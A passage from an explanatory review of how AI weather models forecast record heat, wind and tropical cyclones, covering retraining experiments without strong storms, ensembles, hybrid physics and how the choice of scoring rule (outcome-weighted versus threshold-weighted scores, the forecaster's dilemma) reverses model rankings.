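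For temperature, the results depend heavily on how errors are measured. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the main AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead took one fixed set of records from ERA5 and measured every model's errors against each reference.

| RMSE on the records of 2020, two days ahead | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES starting states | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES starting states |
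|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| Fuxi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Which model forecasts heat records best depends on the reference data. The AI models have lower errors when all models are scored against ERA5, but HRES has lower errors when they are scored against its own starting states. Each model is usually scored against its own reference, which gives HRES the lead, with an error of 0.87 K compared with about 1.4 K for the AI models. The ranking for cold records also reverses with the choice of reference, so it isn't clear that HRES was better at forecasting the intensity of temperature records.

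HRES had smaller errors on wind records under both references, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness in the AI models. But some of that advantage may come from HRES forecasting stronger winds overall, since a model that does so will tend to come closer when the wind is exceptional. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and GraphCast forecast 1,210, while ERA5 contained 2,676.

The training data for the GraphCast versions tested also complicates the idea that the model failed because it had to extrapolate. The version used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the supposedly unprecedented values may not have exceeded its training data. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the operational version on HRES data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, yet it still did worse than HRES on records. This suggests that a lack of examples was not the only problem,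 though training on a record once doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

### Training without the strongest storms

A cleaner way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

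The team measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Starting from ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the training data. To check whether having less data affected the results, they made a control set by removing a random quarter of the data while keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each excluded strong storms from one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the model on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

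They then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5. Each copy made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 5,100 per training set.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the difference most clearly. The copies trained on the full data or on the control set made 255 forecasts each, and almost all showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Every forecast made without strong cyclones in the training data showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days. Someone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 hurricane.

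The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began while a cyclone was still weak, it intensified for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening near the 988 threshold. In forecasts that began when it was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, it weakened towards values within the training range. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

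All 25 copies had the same design and training goal, so averaging alone can't explain the gap between them, but the storms missing from some copies' training data can. The copies trained on all the data also forecast the strongest cyclones as somewhat too weak, which could come from averaging, from the scarcity of such storms or from both.

The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other copies did. A scorecard of average errors would have shown almost no difference between a model that could forecast a Category 5 storm and one that couldn't.

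The result comes from a single, older model, FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues expect it to hold for other models that learn in a similar way, but testing this by training 25 copies of a larger model would take a great deal of computing power.

### How experience elsewhere can help

Leaving out strong storms from one ocean at a time had a much milder effect. The copies trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as copies trained on the full dataset. Removing the North Atlantic storms gave a similar result. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the model's inputs contain enough geographical information to tie what it learns to a particular place.

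Examples of low pressure alone weren't enough. Even the dataset without strong tropical cyclones contained many storms below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics. But those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so winds and pressure develop differently in the two. The training data seem to need examples of a similar process at similar strength, rather than just equally low pressure.

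The rain that fell on the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 fits this explanation. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports up to 259.5 millimetres in 24 hours, apparently a national record. Dubai Airport had 144 millimetres, about a year and a half's worth. The rainfall was roughly twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. Yet the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast the event up to eight days ahead.

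Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, call this "translocation", as distinct from extrapolation. The proposed explanation is that GraphCast's training data included similar storms in other parts of the world, and the model could apply what it learned from them to Dubai. In an interview quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh called the finding encouraging and unexpected. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the cyclone experiment. Confirming it would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms.

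If translocation (applying what a model learned about extremes in one region to another) is common, many local records may not require extrapolation. Britain first recorded 40°C in July 2022, but that is an ordinary summer temperature in parts of the Sahara. AI models often rescale temperature by its global average and spread, so 40°C isn't an unusually large input. The weather pattern that brings such heat to London may still be unlike those in the training data. But a local record is a poor guide to how far an event lies from everything in a global model's training data. The cyclone experiment is most relevant to events with no close match anywhere in that data.

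### Do ensembles still underpredict records?

An AI ensemble doesn't need to average the possible outcomes. In the earlier example, a good ensemble of 50 members would have about ten with winds of 40 metres per second and forty with winds of 15. The mean is still 20, but the forecast still includes the storm. If averaging is the main cause of the missing records, ensembles should recover many of them.

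WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast underpredict some heat records, but less often than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS. Wessel and colleagues compared the three on land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ENS, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

The AI ensembles also predicted about the right number of records. An ensemble's frequency bias is the number of records it predicts, calculated by adding up its forecast probabilities, divided by the number observed, so 1 is ideal. Three days ahead, the bias was about 1.03 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.05 for GenCast. The physics-based ensemble, ENS, predicted too few records, with a bias of 0.68.

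On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every ENS forecast made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast higher temperatures than occurred.

Part of the AI ensembles' advantage over ENS arises because ENS members' forecasts near the ground tend to be too similar, a problem forecasters already know how to reduce. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to ENS, the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% too many records.

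These figures come from comparisons with the starting states of HRES. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles performed closer to ENS overall, and ENS did better on some measures. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again missed fewer records than ENS, but about half of the records were still hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for ENS. The mismatch between a station and its grid cell probably explains some of those misses.

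Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at records broken by wider margins, using four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. They measured each margin against the usual year-to-year variation in that month's highest temperature. If the models had a common ceiling, all of them should have predicted too few records with large margins. In forecasts made two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen predicted too few records that beat the old one by more than two standard deviations, with frequency biases of 0.68 and 0.64. But U-Cast and a small version of GenCast predicted more than twice as many as occurred. ENS predicted eight times as many, perhaps partly because the team defined records from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of ENS. Only 28 grid-cell cases exceeded this threshold, and several may belong to the same heatwave, so these numbers are very uncertain.

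The results for wind were less consistent. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted about five times as many wind records with such large margins as occurred, whereas the older models predicted too few. Changing the training goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will predict records at the right frequency.

Underprediction has clearly persisted for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 still made peak winds too weak in the cyclones of 2025, especially at short and intermediate lead times. Both models had been fine-tuned on HRES data, but their storm intensities remained closer to those in ERA5, which were even weaker. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. The training data may therefore be a third cause, separate from averaging and extrapolation, because a model that reproduced ERA5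 perfectly would still make these storms too weak.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (October 2026) still lists poor performance on unprecedented records as a fundamental limitation of AI weather models. The ensemble results show that this claim is too broad for heat, at least when the models are compared with ENS. But Wessel and colleagues say they haven't ruled out limits to extrapolation. They suggest retraining such models without extreme events in the training data, as in the FourCastNet experiment.

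### Adding simulated extremes

If the training data lack strong events, developers could add simulated ones. Physics-based models can produce storms and heatwaves far more extreme than those of the past few decades. Zhang and colleagues consider this approach promising, citing FourCastNet's improvement when its training data included strong cyclones. But those were historical storms that the experimenters had removed and then restored, so the experiment shows that strong examples help but doesn't establish that simulated ones would work as well as real ones.

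Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare events more weight in training, though simpler, can't help with events that are missing from the data altogether. They favour using physics-based models to generate the missing storms. One method wastes less computing by running many simulations, stopping those heading for ordinary weather and copying those moving towards an extreme. An AI forecast, which takes little computing, could help choose which simulations to continue. It is then difficult to place an artificial cyclone in a realistic global atmosphere without teaching the AI model something false about the cyclone's surroundings.

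In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) take real storms and adjust their initial conditions step by step towards a chosen extreme, using a weather model that lets them calculate how each small change affects the outcome. Small changes to Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The new storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar alternatives for four other Atlantic hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data.

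A generative model could also invent the extremes. Sun and colleagues doubted this in 2025 because no such model had been shown to produce realistic events beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It describes StormGen, a rainfall generator whose developers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and told it to produce an extreme one, without giving it the real storm's duration or intensity. Many of the generated storms went beyond the limit of the training data.

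This outcome differs from FourCastNet's, but the two models also had different tasks. StormGen was given a cue to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict from the state of the atmosphere whether one is coming. StormGen's results are therefore more relevant to estimating flood risk or supplying training examples than to whether an AI model would issue a correct warning.

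### Adding physics

Hybrid models keep some of the equations that purely data-driven models leave out, in the hope that these will still hold in conditions the training data don't cover. Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts for 2020 from the hybrid model NeuralGCM with those of ENS. NeuralGCM was better for most levels of extreme heat, but the difference on records was not statistically significant. The comparison used temperatures about a kilometre and a half above the ground on a coarse grid, because NeuralGCM doesn't forecast temperature near the surface. It therefore gives little information about the heat people would experience.

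Adding a physical rule to the training goal may not help much either. In a real cyclone, the winds around the centre are in close balance with the pressure differences that drive them. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But copies trained on data that included strong cyclones broke it about as badly, and they still forecast those storms far better than copies trained without them. Correcting the balance would make the forecasts more realistic, but it probably wouldn't make up for a lack of strong cyclones in the training data.

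A more practical combination uses AI models for large-scale weather patterns, which they predict well and which also steer cyclones, and a detailed physics-based model for local intensity. For the North China floods of July 2023, researchers ran a regional physics-based model using Pangu-Weather's forecast for the conditions at its edges, instead of the usual American global forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this setup gave useful forecasts up to 8.5 days ahead, instead of three, of where more than 400 millimetres of rain would fall.

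## Why the ranking on extremes changes with the score

Zhang and colleagues concluded that HRES predicts records better than AI models do, but other researchers who studied many of the same forecasts reached different conclusions. *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) found that GraphCast was slightly better than HRES on the most extreme 5% of temperatures and winds in 2020. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI forecasts for 2020 generally held more information about extremes than HRES forecasts did, even for records.

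The rankings differ partly because they use different definitions of an extreme event and different data as the truth, but mostly because of how they treat false alarms. Over land, HRES forecasts many more records than the AI models do, so it misses fewer real ones but raises more false alarms. Its rank therefore depends on how a score weighs misses against false alarms.

### Two studies that scored only extremes

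Olivetti and Messori used the same kind of score as Zhang and colleagues. Both teams calculated each model's error only on cases in which extreme weather occurred, so the kind of score can't explain why they disagree.

The teams defined extremes differently. Olivetti and Messori pooled a year of values from the whole world and took the top 5%, or one value in 20, whereas the heat records of 2020 were about one in 1,100. Because they pooled the values, their hot extremes came mostly from hot places, where such days may be normal for the season. The teams also used different references. Olivetti and Messori started GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES from the same states and scored all three against ERA5, which tends to favour the AI models.

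Five days ahead, Olivetti and Messori found an RMSE of 1.54 K for GraphCast on the hottest 5% of values, compared with 1.73 K for HRES. GraphCast also had a lower error on the hottest 1%. But on the coldest 1%, HRES beat both AI models at every lead time. This may be because more of those values come from Antarctica, where the reanalysis used for training is less reliable. HRES was also significantly better on hot extremes in North America and East Asia. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Olivetti and Messori also found that the AI models' advantage tends to shrink, and sometimes disappears, as events become more extreme.

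### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only when an extreme occurred rewards predicting extremes too often. If people check forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster does best by predicting disaster every day, because nobody checks the days with false alarms. An honest forecaster then has to choose between issuing good forecasts and looking good after a disaster, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

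The public often judges forecasters only after an extreme event. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn residents. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast of demand will look too low if the manager checks it only on such days.

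Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, in which a third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. The ideal forecast used all the predictable information. An "extremist" forecast added 2.5 standard deviations to the ideal one every time. Over all cases, the ideal forecast had an MSE of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower MSE, 1.61 against 2.12 for the ideal forecast, even though it was far too high in most cases.

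The dilemma is weaker when outcomes are easier to predict. In the same simulation, the ideal forecast also won on the highest outcomes once chance affected them little enough. Scoring only observed records should therefore distort comparisons of one-day forecasts less than comparisons of ten-day forecasts.

One way around the problem is to select cases by what the models forecast. If a model is unbiased, observed temperatures should average 39 degrees on the days it forecasts 39 degrees. If it exaggerates, they will average less. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they examined cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. However, Olivetti and Messori point out that forecast extremes match real ones less and less at long lead times, so the sample becomes less representative of the events of interest. They think this tends to favour AI models.

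### Scores that include false alarms

Let x be the forecast, y the outcome and t a threshold, such as the old record. Scoring only the observed extremes gives the outcome-weighted MSE:

outcome-weighted MSE = average of (x − y)² over the cases with y > t

The forecast with the lowest expected score is the average outcome among cases that cross the threshold, however unlikely a crossing is. In the earlier example of a storm with a 20% chance, that forecast is 40 metres per second every time.

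The threshold-weighted MSE, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, is an average over all cases. Each case contributes:

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

The small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. The formula is easier to follow with u = x − t, the forecast's distance above the threshold, and v = y − t, the outcome's distance above it. A negative distance means that the forecast or outcome is below the threshold.

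| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Above threshold | Above threshold | (u − v)² |
| Miss | Below | Above | v² |
| False alarm | Above | Below | u² − 2uv |
| No extreme forecast or observed | Below | Below | 0 |

When the forecast and the outcome are both at a distance a from the threshold, a miss has v = a, so it contributes a². A false alarm has u = a and v = −a, so it contributes a² − 2a(−a) = 3a², three times as much as the miss.

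Taggart's method splits the squared error of a forecast into a part for values above a threshold and a part for values below it. Suppose the threshold is an old record of 37 degrees. A forecast of 35 when the temperature reaches 39 is a miss, and a forecast of 39 when it reaches only 35 is a false alarm. Both have a squared error of 16, but the part above the threshold is 4 for the miss and 12 for the false alarm. A study of heat records leaves out the part below, which is 12 for the miss and 4 for the false alarm.

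The ratio is three only for mirrored errors. A forecast of 37.1 followed by an outcome of 35 adds just 0.41. An outcome of 39 adds 4 whether the forecast was 36.9 or 25, because the score doesn't depend on how far below the threshold a forecast was.

This imbalance arises because the score, like the ordinary MSE, is lowest on average for a forecast of the mean. It doesn't reflect how much harm misses and false alarms do in practice. Rewarding a forecast of the mean makes the score hard to game, but it also suits AI models trained to minimise squared error.

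Probability forecasts need a different score. The threshold-weighted CRPS is the usual choice:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from t to infinity

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The score squares the gap between the two at each value above the threshold and adds up the results. It counts false alarms, because when the outcome stays below the threshold, any probability the forecast gave to values above it raises the score.

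The choice of score matters a lot in the storm example with the threshold at 35 metres per second. The "single realistic run" forecasts the storm a fifth of the time but cannot predict when it will come.

| Forecast | MSE, all cases | Outcome-weighted MSE | Threshold-weighted MSE | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20, the mean | 100 | 400 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Single realistic run | 200 | 500 | 40 | 1.6 |
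| Always 40 | 500 | 0 | 180 | 4.0 |
| 20% chance of 40, 80% chance of 15 | – | – | – | 0.8 |

Forecasting a storm every day gives a perfect outcome-weighted MSE but the worst result on every other score. Always forecasting 20 gives the best threshold-weighted MSE, although it never warns of a storm. The forecast with the true odds ranks first only on the threshold-weighted CRPS.

HRES and the older AI models don't issue probabilities, so the June study converts their single forecasts into distributions before scoring them. For each place and lead time, Biegert and colleagues sort a year of forecasts by value and give each value the distribution that best fits the outcomes that followed, as long as a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. If a model forecasts 34 degrees whenever the temperature reaches 37, the conversion corrects the error, so it doesn't count against the model.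 They call the resulting score the threshold-weighted potential CRPS because it measures how well a forecast could do after correction.

### One set of forecasts, several rankings

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much the score matters by changing the score and keeping everything else the same. It covers HRES and three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. The two sides of this dispute overlap, since Zhongwei Zhang, the second author, also led the study that found HRES better on records, and Sebastian Lerch, the last author, led the work on the forecaster's dilemma.

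The team used 708 forecasts from 2022, a year that was not in any of the AI models' training data. All four models started from the same states, and the team scored them all against the starting states of HRES. The team defined records as in Zhang's earlier study. The main results cover land outside the Antarctic region, at lead times of one to ten days.

| Score | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
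| MSE, all weather | Count like any other error | HRES marginally best at one day; Aurora or GraphCast generally best later |
| Outcome-weighted MSE, records | Ignored | HRES generally best at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS, records | Count, but only after correction | HRES best at short lead times; no consistent winner later |
| Threshold-weighted MSE, records | Count three times as much as mirrored misses | Aurora generally best; HRES worst at longer lead times |

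HRES was better on records under the outcome-weighted MSE, as earlier work had found, but Biegert and colleagues conclude that this finding "appears to be specific to" that score. For example, Pangu-Weather generally had the worst outcome-weighted MSE of the four models, yet at longer lead times it often beat both HRES and GraphCast on the threshold-weighted MSE.

Olivetti and Messori's results for 2020 show a similar reversal. In forecasts made ten days ahead, HRES had a slightly lower RMSE than GraphCast on the windiest 5% of values (5.63 compared with 5.67 metres per second). But GraphCast's threshold-weighted MSE for the same forecasts was 25% lower than that of HRES.

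The ranking changes mostly because the models forecast different numbers of records. In the next table, the miss rate is the share of observed records that a model failed to forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of its record forecasts that were wrong. A frequency bias above 1 means the model forecast more records than were observed.

| Record | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
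|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 48.7% | 45.7% | 0.95 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 69.7% | 37.1% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94.5% | 42.6% | 0.10 |
| Cold | Aurora | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62.3% | 62.1% | 0.99 |
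| Wind | GraphCast | 91.3% | 68.1% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 95.8% | 76.5% | 0.18 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90.2% | 36.0% | 0.15 |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type. Aurora's record forecasts were the most trustworthy, but it made few of them. False alarms accounted for 65–86% of HRES's threshold-weighted MSE, depending on the type of record, while misses accounted for 57–82% of Aurora's. A score that ignores false alarms therefore leaves out most of HRES's error.

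The forecaster's dilemma explains well why HRES wins on observed heat records, since HRES forecast about 50% too many heat records. It is a weaker explanation for cold and wind, where HRES forecast about the right number. HRES may really have had better information about cold and wind records in the first few days of the forecast. It may also have gained from the choice of reference, which Biegert and colleagues accept slightly favours it.

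The ranking also depends on the region. When the team added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat fell from 1.52 to 0.36, so it went from forecasting too many heat records to far too few. Aurora then had a lower outcome-weighted MSE than HRES on heat records at every lead time. HRES remained ahead on cold and wind records.

The study also covers only one year and one physics-based model, and its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if errors at neighbouring places and times were independent. These limits matter less for its main point, since the reversals come from applying different scores to the same forecasts.

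### What a miss costs

Someone who has to decide whether to issue warnings needs to know how many misses and false alarms to expect. The rates for heat records over land translate into these numbers for every 1,000 records that occurred:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |
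| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |

For example, HRES forecast 1,521 records for every 1,000 that occurred, and 65.09% of 1,521 is 990.

If a miss has weight m and a false alarm has weight f, the weighted error totals for heat records are 469m + 990f for HRES and 732m + 112f for Aurora. HRES has 263 fewer misses but 878 more false alarms, so it is the better source of warnings only if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold falls to about 2.1 for cold records and 2.0 for wind records. GraphCast never has the lowest total for heat, because Aurora's is lower when misses have little weight relative to false alarms, and HRES's is lower when they have more.

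Many real decisions are well past these break-even points. In the earlier example, putting relief supplies in place cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent. If the supplies cost 1, a false alarm wastes 1, while a miss causes harm of 20 but saves the 1, for a net loss of 19. A miss is therefore 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and HRES would be much the better guide. Aurora could be better for a measure that is expensive compared with the harm it prevents, such as closing a port for a record wind that might do little damage.

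This sum is too simple to settle which model a weather service should use. It pools lead times from one to ten days, and HRES's false alarms add much more to its score at longer lead times, so the break-even point for tomorrow's forecast could be quite different. It also treats a miss of a tenth of a degree the same as a miss of five degrees, and it counts a large heatwave once for every grid cell it covers.

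The sum also assumes that the service warns people only when the forecast is above the record. A service that knew Aurora's forecasts ran low could warn whenever Aurora's forecast came within a degree or two of the record. It would catch more records and raise more false alarms. Whether it would then do better than with HRES depends on how well Aurora's forecasts separate record-breaking days from days that come close.

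### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast can be badly calibrated, so that its numbers can't be taken at face value, or it can fail to discriminate between different outcomes. A thermometer that always reads three degrees low is badly calibrated, but it still discriminates perfectly between warm and cold days, so anyone who knows about the fault can correct it. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, no correction will help, because it gives the same reading on warm and cold days.

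Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average score:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

For the ordinary MSE, uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for every model. The other two terms come from grouping the forecasts by value and averaging the outcomes that followed each value. Discrimination is the variance of those averages, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between them and the forecasts.

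In the storm example, the variance of the wind is 100. A single realistic run can't predict when the storm will come, so the wind averages 20 whether the run forecasts 40 or 15. The run's discrimination is zero and its miscalibration is 100, so its MSE is 200. A constant forecast of 20 is equally uninformative, with zero discrimination, but its miscalibration is also zero, so its MSE is 100.

Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted MSE for records in the same way. All the models had broadly similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was generally the weakest. Most of the difference between their scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES. This suggests that the models' forecasts contain roughly the same amount of information about coming records and differ mainly in how readily they predict them.

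Calling HRES "miscalibrated" is harsh, though, because the definition assumes that a forecast is meant to be the mean. HRES, like the single run in the example, would count as miscalibrated even if its physics were perfect. The result does show, as most forecasters already know, that users shouldn't read a ten-day HRES forecast of a record as the most likely outcome.

One earlier result is hard to reconcile with equal discrimination. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted HRES and GraphCast to catch the same share of records, HRES still had fewer false alarms. The adjustment removes much of the difference in how readily the models forecast extremes, so the result suggests that HRES's forecasts contained better information about the records of 2020. The October study used a different year and a more flexible correction, which adjusts the forecasts separately at each place and can fix local errors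 that a uniform adjustment leaves in. Running both tests on the same forecasts would show which of these differences matters.

### What a forecast could deliver after correction

The June study focuses on discrimination, and the AI models did best in it. It covers HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi in 2020, with about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs for each variable and lead time. Unlike the other studies of extremes discussed here, it also includes rain. On records for the calendar month, GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted potential CRPS than HRES for every variable and lead time. Its advantage for rain was especially large at short lead times.

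GraphCast also generally stayed ahead when Biegert and colleagues switched the reference from ERA5 to the starting states of HRES. However, the training data for that version of GraphCast included 2020, which weakens this evidence.

The lead is also less clear at individual places. For values above the 99th percentile, the team tested whether any model was significantly better than all the others at each grid point, for each variable and lead time. In 93.5% of cases, none was. In another 3.4%, every AI model beat HRES but no single one stood out. A local weather service couldn't identify a best model from these results, although real differences could easily go undetected because a year of forecasts at one place contains few extremes.

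A more basic problem is that the potential CRPS describes a corrected forecast that nobody had at the time, because the team fitted the correction to the outcomes of the same year it scored. Only about a third of grid points had any monthly heat records in 2020, and those that did had about three on average. How the correction treated a place's records therefore depended on the same few records used to score it.

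Biegert and colleagues tested how much of this potential a forecaster could use by fitting the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applying it to 2020. They could do this only for HRES and Pangu-Weather. Above the 99th percentile, the ranking mostly stayed the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. But both models' scores worsened by more than the gap between the two models. For air pressure one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as when the correction had used the 2020 outcomes.

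After the correction, the two models had identical scores on new records. The correction can only give probability to values in the data used to fit it, and none of those values was above the existing record. It therefore gave every new record a probability of zero, whichever model it started from, and the score was the average margin by which new records exceeded the old ones. A method that extends the distribution beyond past values might do better, but it would have to make assumptions about how fast the probabilities decline.

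The potential CRPS is still useful to someone who corrects forecasts before using them, as many weather services do. It also seems to be a reasonable guide to how ensembles perform. Across places and lead times, GraphCast's potential score tracked the actual threshold-weighted CRPS of GenCast, and the score for HRES tracked that of ENS. But the possibility of correction doesn't help people who read the raw forecast and see 34 degrees for a day that reaches 37.

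### The limits of scoring the tail

Even a well-designed tail score may separate good forecasts from poor ones only weakly. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS heavily penalized the extremist forecast, which scored 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the ideal forecast. But an uninformative forecast, which gave the same long-run distribution every day, scored 0.019. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes a great many cases.

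Lerch and colleagues also tested whether tail scores identify the right forecast better than ordinary scores do, and found that they usually don't. When one of the competing forecasts was the true distribution, an ordinary score for probability forecasts was often better at identifying it, because it used all the data instead of a handful of extremes. This favours the ordinary scorecard, but the result applies to forecasts of full distributions, and the MSE of a single forecast doesn't measure how a model spreads probability over the tail.

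The extreme value index describes how quickly the chance of ever larger values falls away. Engineers use this kind of information to estimate a flood far worse than any on record. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, under fairly general conditions, no scoring function has its lowest expected value exactly when a forecaster correctly reports quantities like this one, and more data can't remove this limit.

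A forecast with a badly wrong tail can incur only a small CRPS penalty. If the true distribution is F and the forecast is G, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the integral of (F − G)². Suppose G is a mixture of 99.9% F and 0.1% H, where H has a much heavier tail. Then F − G is a thousandth of F − H, so the penalty is a millionth of the penalty for forecasting H. But far enough into the tail, almost all of G's probability comes from H, and the forecast chance of a catastrophic flood could be far too high. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that a small difference in scores doesn't mean that two models have similar tails.

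The proof doesn't rule out scoring forecasts at a fixed threshold. If days above 40 degrees occur often enough, data can be used to check whether a model gives good probabilities for them. But no average score can confirm that a model's tail has the right shape beyond the range of the observations.

Checking the forecast probabilities directly can help in the part of the tail that does have data. In 2025 Sam Allen, who also worked on both of the Biegert studies, and three colleagues proposed a set of such checks, called tail calibration. They test whether a forecast's probabilities are reliable above a high threshold. If a model gives a 10% chance of a record on 1,000 occasions, about 100 records should occur. A forecast that always gives the long-run frequency can pass such a test without helping anyone decide when to issue a warning, so evaluators also need a measure of discrimination.

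## Tropical cyclones: a known weakness that was measured and reduced

Hurricane forecasters score predictions of a storm's path separately from predictions of its strength, so they soon found that AI weather models put tropical cyclones in roughly the right place but made almost all of them too weak. Two research teams have since reduced the error in strength to about that of the best forecasts available. Sudden strengthening is still hard to predict, and the leading AI model does worse on it than you would expect from its average error.

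### Why path and strength are different tasks

A tropical cyclone (a hurricane in the Atlantic, a typhoon in the western Pacific) moves with the large-scale winds around it. Its track therefore depends on weather patterns that span whole oceans, which a grid with cells 28 km across represents well. Its intensity, meaning its highest sustained wind near the surface, depends on much smaller processes near the centre, such as thunderstorms and the transfer of heat from the sea to the air. In a typical storm, the strongest winds blow about 40 km from the centre. Only one or two grid cells separate them from the calm in the middle, so the grid blends the peak with the weaker winds beside it. The reanalysis used to train AI models has a similar grid and blurs storms in the same way.

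### Early AI models: good tracks, weak storms

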